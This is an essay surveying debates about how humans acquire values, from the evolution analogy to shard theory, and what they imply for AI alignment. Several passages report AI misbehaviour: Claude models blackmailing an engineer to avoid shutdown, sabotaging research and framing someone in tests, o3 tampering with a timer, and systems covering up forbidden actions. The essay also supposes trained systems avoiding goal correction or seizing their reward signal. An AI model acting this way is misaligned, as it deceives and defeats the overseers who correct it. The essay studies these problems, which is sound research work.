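where $k$ is the importance of the task. If $k = 0.1$, an animal born with 94% accuracy has a 99.4% chance of surviving the first step, and one that starts by guessing, with 10% accuracy, has a 91% chance. In their simulation, the animals with innate ability took over the population within several dozen generations.

Byrnes replies that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and doesn't consider that the cortex and brainstem might differ. Many of the behaviours that impress Zador could come from the steering subsystem, as the mouse's escape from birds does. Fast learning doesn't require ready-made knowledge. Engineers can make an image network learn faster by building in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, even if all its weights start out random. Shuvaev and colleagues also admit that their model doesn't explain the long helplessness of young mammals,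 which we would expect if most of the brain had to learn from scratch. Byrnes has the stronger argument, though some innate content in the cortex would not be surprising.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to calling any of this programming. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), he agrees that genes do not encode the strengths of synapses, and adds that they contain no map of the brain, even of its main areas. They specify proteins and constrain development. A mutation might lead to a bigger brain, but not to a new connection between two chosen neurons. He also argues that programmers write instructions for a purpose, while natural selection has none. Brains don't program themselves either, since a cat can't rewire itself to play chess.

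Brette also thinks computer models impose a false distinction between a network's weights, which the modeller sets, and its activity, which changes as the network runs. In a brain, the synapses change too, and nobody sets them from outside.

These are good reasons to distrust the phrase "source code", which Byrnes uses for the genome. Software has separate modules because programmers find them convenient, and a brain that grew may not divide neatly into learning and steering. But a rough picture of the brain can be useful even if brains are not programmable, as long as synapses change in regular ways that can be described briefly. Brette accepts that particular processes govern those changes. His argument also suggests a limit on what evolution can teach an engineer. Natural selection could influence people's goals only by altering how their brains develop, whereas an engineer can rewrite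 the reward function or change any weight.

### Simple abilities and intricate motives

If Byrnes is right, the sceptics' assumption is wrong about people's abilities but closer to the truth about their motives. A few learning methods, repeated across most of the brain, would explain how people come to understand physics or plan a holiday. Their motives would depend on a much more intricate collection of circuits in the remaining tenth.

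This is bad for alignment, because the easier discovery is the one that makes AI more powerful. Byrnes wishes researchers would stop studying the details of how the brain learns until safety work is much further along. He expects developers of brain-like AI to copy the learning subsystem and add only the drives it needs to become intelligent, such as curiosity, and a reward for whatever they want done. They could leave out concern for other people, since some sociopaths reason and plan very well without much of it.

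This matters most if future AI resembles the brain. Marblestone acknowledges in Asterisk that if language models can reach general intelligence on their own, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's account. He also says the account's details are far from validated, and warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

Chen and Macosko say that neuroscientists can't count on finding shared principles in the steering subsystem and will have to study its thousands of cell types exhaustively. Alignment researchers could manage with less detail, because they don't need to understand circuits unrelated to motives, such as those that control swallowing. Neuroscientists have already found groups of cells that drive thirst, itching, nausea and the experience of isolation in rodents, without having a complete account of the brain.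 Finding the cells that make people care about one another is a similar task, although nobody knows how many there are or how much they depend on the rest of the brain.

Even the rough picture clarifies one problem. Natural selection would favour a brain that wanted many descendants, but genes can't attach a reward to that idea, because its location in the cortex depends on what each person learns, and some people never form it. Similarly, the engineer's system may eventually develop a concept of a clean river, but she doesn't know where in its weights to find it, and early in training it won't be there. She could have worked this out without studying brains, but she would not have known that the problem has at least a partial solution. People come to care about their friends, even though no gene describes any of them.

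## What human evolution shows about goals acquired through training

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but very few people try to leave as many copies of their genes as they can. They use contraception, and they spend money on ice cream that could have gone towards raising another child. Some alignment researchers see this as a warning about AI. They argue from three premises:

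1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness, which counts help given to relatives who carry the same genes.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food and sex. These once led fairly reliably to descendants, but now they often don't.
3. AI training is also an outer process that keeps whatever gets good results.

So a trained AI may want things its makers did not intend, because those things went along with good results during training.

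Hubinger and colleagues used the example of human evolution with some caution, calling it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a thing can happen. They suggested that it might happen because proxy goals save computation. To learn not to stub its toe, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. AI training might favour proxies for the same reason.

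Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as saying that you can predict little from a mind's training about what it will want elsewhere. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that people would like sucralose.

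The book's online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* adds the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts, probably without knowing that this will feed them later. Their ancestors had to survive winters before any of them could plan ahead, so selection favoured an urge to hide nuts. Yudkowsky and Soares think language models have acquired similar urges. Training often rewarded the models for flattering users, and some models kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many such misdirected drives and to cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing them.

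### What natural selection adjusts

Quintin Pope thinks evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he points out that natural selection has never adjusted anyone's values directly. It changes genes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and these, together with experience, produce a person's values. If you knew how a woman's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and everything that has happened to her, you would learn nothing more about what she wants from her evolutionary history.

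In a later post, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope compares the genome to an AI's training code and the brain's connections to the AI's weights. Natural selection changes the genome, whereas training changes the weights but not the code.

A child born in a city today starts learning there, with a new brain, and was never trained on the savannah. The usual argument from contraception is therefore wrong to treat prehistoric life as training and modern life as deployment. Pope would expect two learners trained in different places to differ more than one learner differs before and after a move, so the contrast between ancient and modern people exaggerates how much a single AI will change after training.

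Pope explains the liking for ice cream just as simply. When a girl tastes it, innate circuits reward her, and she becomes keener to find more. He concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, but admits that this isn't easy because they often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know. His advice also doesn't cover every case. If nobody moves the gauge while the engineer's river system is in training, the system never earns a reward for moving it, but it may still have learned to aim for low readings.

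Pope also argues that selection could not have made people care about fitness itself. Yudkowsky had written in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. Selection can favour a trait only if individuals vary in it, and prehistoric people could not vary in how much they valued fitness if none of them could think of it. By contrast, an AI trained on human writing will probably have a concept of human values while its developers are still training it.

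### Learning that dies with the learner

Selection and AI training also differ in what they keep. When an animal dies, most of what it learned is lost. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates the scale of this loss. If a brain makes two small changes a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the number of changes in one brain per generation is

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{9}$$

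Selection adjusts a species' genes once per generation, while people also pass on some of what they learn through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. Some researchers, including Soares, expect AI to make a similar leap, called a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities extend to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. Pope replies that AI developers do not delete a network after each adjustment, so AI can't make a comparable leap by starting to keep learning that used to be lost. He compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers have nothing to learn from this. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but he expects alignment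 methods to mostly keep working if it does.

### Replies to Pope

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and AI training differ, but think the difference makes good values less likely in AI. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the genome is too small to hold complete instructions for when to fake friendship, and that genes that made people real friends were a simpler way to make them look like good friends. AI training adjusts billions or trillions of weights, so a model could store a huge number of friendly phrases and gestures without being friendly.

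This hypothesis about how friendship evolved is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists have no complete theory of how it did. The hypothesis also weakens their original argument. If the genome's limited size explains why people became real friends, it may also help explain why they became fond of sugar instead of nutrition, and AI training has no such limit.

Another reply compares natural selection to the programmers instead of the training process. Programmers choose an AI's rewards, much as selection shaped the brain's innate ones, and either set of rewards can have unwelcome results. Pope rejects this version too, because the influences on programmers' choices are so unlike the influences on selection. That seems too quick, since a programmer who rewards high ratings because helpful answers usually get them is doing much the same thing as selection did when it gave people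 a taste for sugar. But the programmer can notice the problem and change the reward before training the next model, whereas evolution took many generations to change a reward.

In the comments on Pope's 2022 post, Wei Dai asked why the brain's innate rewards are such imperfect proxies for fitness. He suggested that better targets may have been too hard to instil, so evolution produced ones that were easy enough. He added that evolution had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one failure would be a global catastrophe. Nora Belrose was more hopeful. She argued that people learn to value food, love and revenge fairly reliably because these give them frequent feedback within their lifetimes. She concluded that if evolution ended up with goals that are easy to learn, alignment should be easy.

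Wei Dai pointed out that some people also care about things that give them no such feedback, such as the very distant future. Belrose replied that people needed thousands of years of culture to develop the idea of a long future they could affect, and that developers could train AI to imitate the thinking that leads people to care about it. This might work, but an AI could imitate people's reasons for caring about the future without caring about it.

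### Are people a failure?

The second premise is also disputed. Humans, the only species known to have developed advanced technology, are over 10,000 times as numerous as one would expect of a typical great ape, according to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a forum post from 2023. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might find the ruins of cities built by earlier intelligent species, such as dinosaurs, but we have found none.

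One commenter objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Suppose a gene helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's number of offspring. The gene will spread even if the species dies out as a result. By this standard, a couple who could raise six children and choose to have one are not doing what selection favours, however large the human population is.

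*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks parents whether almost everything of value would be lost if their children moved to silicon bodies without genomes, and whether they would agree to die and be replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would say yes to either. Humans can therefore become numerous without wanting what selection favoured. Similarly, an AI system trained to keep a river clean may do so for years while pursuing only a good reading on the pollution gauge, so the clean river is little reassurance to its engineer.

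Kaj Sotala thinks the comparison misdescribes selection in the first place. His post is called *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, and its alternative title gives his conclusion: *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He imagines breeding moths for pale wings. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a pale gene, 48 have one pale and one dark, and 16 have two dark. He lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third:

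| | Pale gene | Dark gene |
|---|---|---|
| Copies before breeding | 120 | 80 |
| Copies in the next generation, if each breeding moth contributes 100 | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Fitness (copies after ÷ copies before) | 45 | 32.5 |

The breeder is selecting for pale wings, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he is doing so. It would be odd to say he is selecting for fitness, since any trait he chose would have ended up with the higher fitness figure.

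The trait that natural selection favours can also change. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours losing it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin useful again. Sotala concludes that people were selected for particular things, such as enjoying sex and caring for children, and that they mostly still want them. Contraception changed less than it seems to have, because people already limited their families by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. An AI developer can keep the selection criterion fixed, so Sotala would expect an AI to stick to it more reliably.

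He is right that nobody tried to give people the goal of fitness, but the argument doesn't need such a goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which criticises the analogy, restates it by treating evolution as a loss function that people do not try to minimise. A trait can also change while the selection criterion stays the same. A commenter on Sotala's post described animals selected for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, but one could equally say that selection always favoured growing whatever fur suits the weather.

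Another commenter noted that old desires can lead to completely new behaviour. People eradicated smallpox, which had been impossible for most of history, out of the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death that their ancestors had. Sotala replied that those ancestors would have understood the project and might have cheered the doctors. He accepts a weak version of the evolution argument, that a trained AI's behaviour may differ from what its makers intended by some unknown amount. He rejects the strong version, that human history shows it will diverge catastrophically by default. His examples are a good reason to doubt the strong version, but they also show that an AI with familiar goals could surprise its makers once it had new ways to pursue them.

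### A learner that something steers

Hubinger and colleagues wrote about optimisers that a training process finds by search. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) describes an alternative, which he calls a steered optimiser. Programmers write the learning and planning algorithm themselves and run it once, for a long time. As the algorithm learns about the world, a separate part of the system monitors it and sends rewards or other signals to influence its goals.

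Evolution searched for the human brain's design over many generations, and in Byrnes's account the brain is also a steered optimiser, because its steering subsystem guides its learning subsystem throughout life. He thinks developers are at least as likely to build a steered optimiser as to find a capable program by search, because search would be very slow if every candidate needed years of learning before anyone could score it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he accepts that developers may automate the choice of some settings, but expects people to design most of the algorithm.

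Byrnes and Pope both reject the evolution analogy, but for partly different reasons. Pope thinks ordinary AI training already resembles learning within a lifetime, while Byrnes is mainly describing a kind of AI he expects people to build later.

People do this kind of steering in ordinary life. Someone who tries a new food and loves it may start planning trips to a different shop to buy more, because the reward has given her a new goal. But she may refuse to try a drug for fear of addiction. She knows the reward would change what she wants, and her present goals lead her to avoid it. The engineer's system could do something similar. If it already had the goal of low readings and could predict that inspections downstream would change its goals, it might avoid them.

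An AI that acquired goals through training might not resist every change to them. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he stopped enjoying chocolate, but if he stopped finding it fulfilling to make the world better, he would want to change his brain so that he did again. A system that cares only about its reward signal, which Byrnes compares to hedonism, would fail in the opposite way. It wouldn't object to being rewarded for new things, but it would have a motive to seize control of the signal. Byrnes would rather steer an AI towards wanting what its programmers intend, though he does not claim to know how.

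### Comparing the two analogies

| | Natural selection | Learning within a life | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Connections in the brain | The network's weights |
| How often | Once a generation | Twice a second, on Pope's cautious estimate | After each batch of examples |
| What signal | Who leaves more descendants | Innate rewards and errors of prediction | A loss or reward that developers choose |
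| What remains | Genes, and a little learning through culture | What the brain has learned, until death | The weights, which developers can copy |

AI training is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution in the first two rows, which matter most for how a system acquires goals.

 

Training still resembles evolution in some ways. As Zador pointed out, it often starts from a random network and needs far more data than a child does. The signal in the third row comes from outside the learner, like selection, but arrives constantly, like the brain's rewards.

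The choice of analogy affects some conclusions more than others:

| Conclusion about AI | If training is like selection | If training is like learning within a life |
|---|---|---|
| It may not adopt its training criterion as a goal | Supported: few people try to maximise fitness | Supported: few people try to maximise reward |
| Its goals will seem alien to its makers | Supported | Mostly not: people tend to value the kinds of things they found rewarding |
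| Developers can correct its goals as it learns | Not supported: selection never intervenes in a life | Supported, unless the learner avoids correction |
| Its goals will survive a large increase in ability | Doubtful | Somewhat supported, but untested |

The first conclusion holds either way. Pope illustrates it with a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it, so they have not simply adopted reward as their goal. A learner's failure to adopt reward as its goal is reassuring if it values the right things, but dangerous if it has come to value gauges instead of what they measure.

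The last conclusion is the least certain. Pope thinks that a dog lover who gained enormous power would be very unlikely to rid the world of dogs, though he adds that many people might ruin themselves by reckless self-modification. Nobody has tested this. One commenter on his post observed that people all have fairly similar abilities, whereas evolution produced everything from ants to humans. Evolution therefore covers a more relevant range of abilities for this question, even if it is the worse comparison in other respects.

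### How much one history can support

Human evolution shows that an outer process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. Because of this one case, nobody can assume that an AI will want whatever its training rewarded, but a single case does not show how often such mismatches happen.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that the case must count for something. If people had turned out to be consciously devoted to spreading their genes, it would be strange not to feel more optimistic about AI. The opposite result should therefore make us less so. Pope replies that this depends on how likely the human result was anyway. Their exchange was mostly about sudden leaps in ability, but the same reasoning applies to goals. Let $G$ be the claim that training processes in general tend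 to produce unintended goals, and $H$ the fact that people don't pursue fitness. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid H)}{P(\text{not } G \mid H)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(H \mid G)}{P(H \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Suppose someone gives $G$ a 50% probability and is certain that $H$ would follow from it. If $H$ had only a 10% chance of occurring without $G$, observing $H$ raises the probability of $G$ to 91%. But if prehistoric people's ignorance of fitness made $H$ 95% likely even without $G$, the probability of $G$ rises only to 51%. Pope's argument about the missing concept is strong, so the second calculation is probably more accurate for an AI that understands what its developers want.

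Pope prefers evidence from lifetime learning partly because there are billions of people to study and only one human evolution. But those people have similar brains and similar innate rewards, so they provide far fewer than billions of independent tests. In 2022 he roughly assigned 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evolution and the rest to other sources, including machine learning. He later said he had shifted a lot of weight towards machine learning results.

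*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles breeding more than natural selection, and breeders have often got what they wanted, including loyal dogs and meaty livestock. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, describes two cases in which animals met the selection criterion in a way nobody had intended. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects began eating larvae instead of breeding less. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted these results, and that AI developers can supervise training in much finer detail than any breeder. Developers would still need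 to know which details to supervise.

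## How people acquire values during their lives

A developer who wants to know which details of training to supervise could start by studying how a person comes to care about something. Shard theory, which Pope and Turner set out in 2022, tries to explain this. It describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that reinforcement builds up during life, each active in particular situations.

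### A child makes a friend

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. Here is a longer version, in which four-year-old Ana meets Leo at nursery:

1. Ana gives Leo half her biscuit and he smiles. Innate circuits in her brain respond to the smile with a reward. They would respond to anyone's smile.
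2. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before the reward, such as the idea of giving Leo something. Machine-learning researchers call this credit assignment.
3. When she next sees Leo, those thoughts come to mind more easily. They don't come to mind in the bath, where nothing reminds her of him.
4. Jokes and games with Leo bring more rewards, and Ana learns more about him. Eventually she can predict that he will be sad if nobody invites him to a party, so her fondness for him affects her plans for events she has never experienced.
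5. Years later, some other children offer to be her friends if she joins in mocking Leo. She can foresee that this would make her care less about him. Because she cares about him now, she refuses.

Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for and against plans. Suppose one carton of juice is left. Ana's liking for juice adds 3 points to the plan of drinking it all and 1 point to the plan of leaving half for Leo. Her friendship subtracts 2 from the first plan and adds 2 to the other, so leaving half wins by 3 to 1. If nothing has reminded her of Leo, only the liking for juice counts, and drinking it all wins by 3 to 1. (The points are only an illustration, since the theory has no agreed formula for how shards combine.)

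Quintin Pope said on the AXRP podcast that a programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but would want to go on being a good person. He thinks people learn which of their preferences to treat as central partly from one another, and partly by using some of their preferences to judge others.

### Being shaped by reward and seeking it

Most people would refuse to press Pope's button, which illustrates that being shaped by reward is different from seeking it. Ana came to care about Leo through rewards, but she doesn't care about him in order to get them.

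Turner makes the same distinction for AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If developers reward a robot for picking up litter, training strengthens the internal steps that led it to recognise litter, look for it and put it away. The robot may then seek litter without seeking reward. Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake.

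*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This seems right for some designs, such as a program that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest. But a program that repeats whatever behaviour training has strengthened need not represent reward at all.

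The word "reward" causes similar trouble in accounts of people. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx points out that researchers expect reward to be both simple enough to match the brain's innate signals and what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. In Ana's case, a response to smiles might be simple enough, but only Leo's happiness comes close to being what she is ultimately trying to achieve.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking AI is more likely than he did in 2022. Children value their friends long before they hear that the brain has a reward system, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model might therefore already think about earning reward, and training could strengthen that thought. Cheating on a test isn't enough to show that this has happened. For example, when o3 tampered with METR's timer, it might have valued a high score or just learned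 that such tricks complete the task.

### What genes can detect

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes can't give Ana a circuit that rewards every thought about helping a friend. His reason, which Byrnes also gave when discussing the mouse's bird detector, is that genes can't specify in advance which neurons will encode a learned concept. This rules out innate detectors for thoughts about death, family or being cheated. Genes can still connect a detector for cute faces to the retina, because the retina's cells are in predictable places.

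Turner argues that genes can't make people care about others by wiring a circuit to the place where the brain forms its concept of a person. Such a circuit would work only if the concept always formed in the same place relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about other people. Turner put the chance that genes detect several of these complex thoughts at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

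Some commenters thought evolution had worked around the problem. One called this proxy matching and gave the example of chicks. An innate circuit makes a newly hatched chick attend to any large moving thing that stays nearby. This is nearly always a parent, and once the chick has learned to recognise it, it follows only that bird. If a person or a glider is there instead, the chick follows that. The commenter thought people avoid incest in a similar way. Those who grew up together seldom find each other attractive, but siblings who grew up apart can, as one would expect if the brain used childhood familiarity as a proxy for kinship.

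Another commenter argued that the brain learns to predict signals from the body. In this view, just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off old fear circuits, so the thought becomes linked to fear without any gene having to locate the thought. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits more, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

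The two sides agree that genes supply a crude detector and learning builds values from it, as with Leo's smile. They disagree about how reliably the detector leads to a particular value. This disagreement matters for AI design because Pope hopes that developers can guide an AI's values by similarly indirect means, without first finding the right concept inside it.

### Conditioning and self-control

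Psychologists have plenty of evidence that rewards and associations shape what people want. Research on fear also fits the idea that innate guidance is simple. According to a comment on Turner's essay, newer research suggests that people have an innate tendency to notice shapes like those of snakes and spiders, rather than an innate fear of the animals, as psychologists used to think. People who pay more attention to snakes have more chances to learn to fear them.

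The same commenter quoted a 1960s study in which Segall and colleagues tested people from 16 societies on an optical illusion that makes two equal lines seem different in length. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. Experience can therefore affect something as basic as judging length. This makes it more plausible that experience also affects values, but it is not direct evidence that it does.

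Conditioning does not fully explain how people acquire values. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, accepts that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but objects that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local in the brain. In the Stroop task, a standard demonstration of top-down control, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour, overriding a strong habit of reading the word.

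People can also apply such control to their values. A man who enjoys sausages might read about pig farming, decide that eating sausages is wrong, and give them up even though he still likes the taste. Before he decided, he had never been rewarded for refusing sausages. A defender of shard theory could say that his existing concern for animals outweighed his liking for sausages once he learned the facts. That is plausible, but the theory can then explain almost any decision by naming a shard, so it needs an independent way to tell which shards a person has.

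Pope's account on AXRP gives thinking a larger role. He said people's values affect both which plans occur to them and how they rank those plans. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, most people think of firefighters carrying her out. They don't think of an explosion that throws her body out, although that would also get her out of the building.

Even praise may do more than strengthen the behaviour it follows. Ho, Cushman and colleagues contrast two ideas of how people teach with rewards and punishments. The teacher might be reinforcing behaviour, or might be communicating with a learner who works out what the teacher wants. If Ana's father praises her for sharing a biscuit, reinforcement would make her more likely to share biscuits. But if she understands why he is pleased, she might also let Leo have a turn on the swing, which nobody has praised her for.

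### The objection from behaviour genetics

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, thinks shard theory makes the newborn mind too blank. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he cites studies of twins, adopted children and DNA which indicate that genes influence most measurable differences in people's values. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

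$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance due to genetic differences}}{\text{total variance}}$$

Miller gives these figures, among others:

| Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Average of 17,804 traits in studies of twins | 49% |
| Political values | About 40% |
| The five main personality traits | About 40% |
| General intelligence | About 20% in infancy, 80% in adulthood |
| Behaviour of non-human animals, averaged over many species | 24% |

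Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that comes from genetic differences, not the share of any one person's trait that genes determine. Suppose scores on a political questionnaire have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from genetic differences, so that heritability is 40%. If every child then went to the same sort of school, and this reduced the rest of the variance from 60 to 20, heritability would rise to $40/60 \approx 67\%$ without any change in people's genes. Heritability also does not show how genes have their effect, or measure the influence of anything that everyone in the population shares, such as a language.

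Turner replied to a similar objection with the example of mathematics. Mathematical ability appears to be heritable, but our ancestors were never under selection pressure to do algebra, so genes probably don't encode it. They might instead affect how well certain areas of the brain learn, or how the neurons there are first connected. Genes could influence political views just as indirectly. A child who finds new experiences unusually rewarding might travel more, meet different people and end up voting differently from her sister.

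A reply to Miller's essay estimated that the brain's innate reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. Small inherited differences in the circuits could therefore lead to large differences between adults.

Miller also argues that if genes couldn't "scan" a finished brain, they couldn't build a heart or a spine either. This misses Turner's point, because a heart grows in much the same place in everyone, whereas the concept of death may not. More interestingly, Miller says that shard theory implies genes should matter less as experience accumulates, but the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood. The theory could accommodate this if older children choose more of their own experiences, so that small innate differences grow. Pope also accepts that the reward circuits change with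 age, for example at puberty.

Growing up in the same family has surprisingly little effect on many traits, and this is the finding that should worry shard theorists most. If parents' rewards were the main source of values, children from one home should resemble each other more than their genes alone would predict. Shard theory is compatible with this finding, because siblings have different friends and their parents may treat them differently. But the finding suggests that parents have less control over how their children turn out than Ana's story might imply, which is relevant to developers who hope to raise an AI like a child.

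### Language and culture

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, agrees with much of shard theory but thinks most human values come from language and culture. In his account, which he calls speculative, a child learns to predict what people say much as a language model does. She notices that people use words like "honest" and "kind" in similar ways and near words like "good". Once her brain has attached reward to some of these concepts, the reward spreads to related ones. She can then value honesty in situations where nobody has rewarded her for it.

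Millidge uses this to explain why certain political opinions tend to go together. Views on taxes and on prisons have little logical connection, but a person who hears the same people defend both may come to feel the same way about both. It would also explain why people can change their values after a conversation or a move to another culture. He thinks culture matters most when people are comfortable, because they no longer have to act on hunger or danger and rely instead on ideas of what someone like them should do.

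According to Millidge, the cortex can also influence the brain's rewards. A photograph of a snake frightens people less than a real snake does because the cortex recognises that it is a picture. If so, the concepts people have learned can help train their later desires, which would give the man with the sausages a way to make his decision last.

A shard theorist could reply that culture works through reinforcement too, since other people's approval is rewarding. The family studies are also a problem for Millidge, because children from the same home hear much of the same talk. They are less of a problem if the culture that matters is that of a whole country or generation, because a study of people who all share it can't detect its effect. Both accounts probably describe part of what happens, since Ana liked Leo's smile before she could talk about friendship but would find it hard to care about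 human rights without the words.

### Do language models acquire values in the same way?

Pope thinks the best way to give an AI human values is to reproduce the process by which people acquire them. On AXRP he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph records the colours more accurately than a second painter could, but it leaves out the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. If nobody knows which features matter, repeating the process is more likely to capture them. Filan objected that a camera offers much finer control. Pope answered that the analogy fails on this point because nobody has a working alternative to deep learning that would correspond to the camera.

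He believes deep learning already resembles the human process. Brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct what they have learned. If the resemblance is close enough, values that a model learns in one setting should carry over to other settings, as Ana's fondness for Leo did.

Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They counted the training text in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

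| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About as much text, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because a person faced the dilemma in those examples and the AI only gave advice, yet the training changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate of harmful choices was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

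The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning also affect the values it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had been trained on different documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These results resemble Millidge's account more than the story of Ana and Leo, because text about values changed how the models behaved in situations the text didn't describe.

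Other results are less encouraging. Claude behaved worse in one of the tests when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, had not carried over well to tasks in which Claude used software tools. Under shard theory, we would expect values to depend on context. But we would find it very odd if a person stopped being honest when someone called her by another name, so models may depend on context more than people do, or in different ways. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. One aim of Anthropic's interpretability researchers is now to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

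The experiments show that explanations and prior reading can change how a model's training generalises, but not that this happens for the same reason as in people. Shard theory is about reinforcement, and most of these experiments trained models to reproduce text. Kutasov and colleagues do report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. A model that writes good reasons for refusing blackmail may care about those reasons, or it may have learned what a decent character would write and do, and the two would look the same in the tests.

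The experiments also do not show that a model would defend its values as Ana defended her friendship. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward the model for harmful behaviour and measure how quickly it began to behave harmfully.

The engineer on the river could train one copy of her system on thousands of examples in which an AI leaves the gauge alone, and another copy on a smaller set in which an AI explains to a worried water inspector why a false reading would harm the people downstream. She should then test both copies on a case that is in neither set, such as a reservoir with a different kind of sensor. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits, so if she also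 trained her system on the reservoir, she would lose her best chance of finding out what it had learned.

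## The brain's innate rewards as a model for AI motivation

Ana's friendship with Leo began with an innate reward for a smile. Byrnes and Adam Marblestone think alignment researchers should find out exactly what the brain innately rewards, because an AI that learns as people do may need similar rewards to care about anyone.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes writes that the source code of a brain-like AI would have a slot for the reward function, and the programmers could put whatever they liked in it. If they chose badly, the AI would not care whether they lived or died. He says nobody knows what they should write. But in people, the brain's steering subsystem already supplies the reward function, and most people end up caring about somebody.

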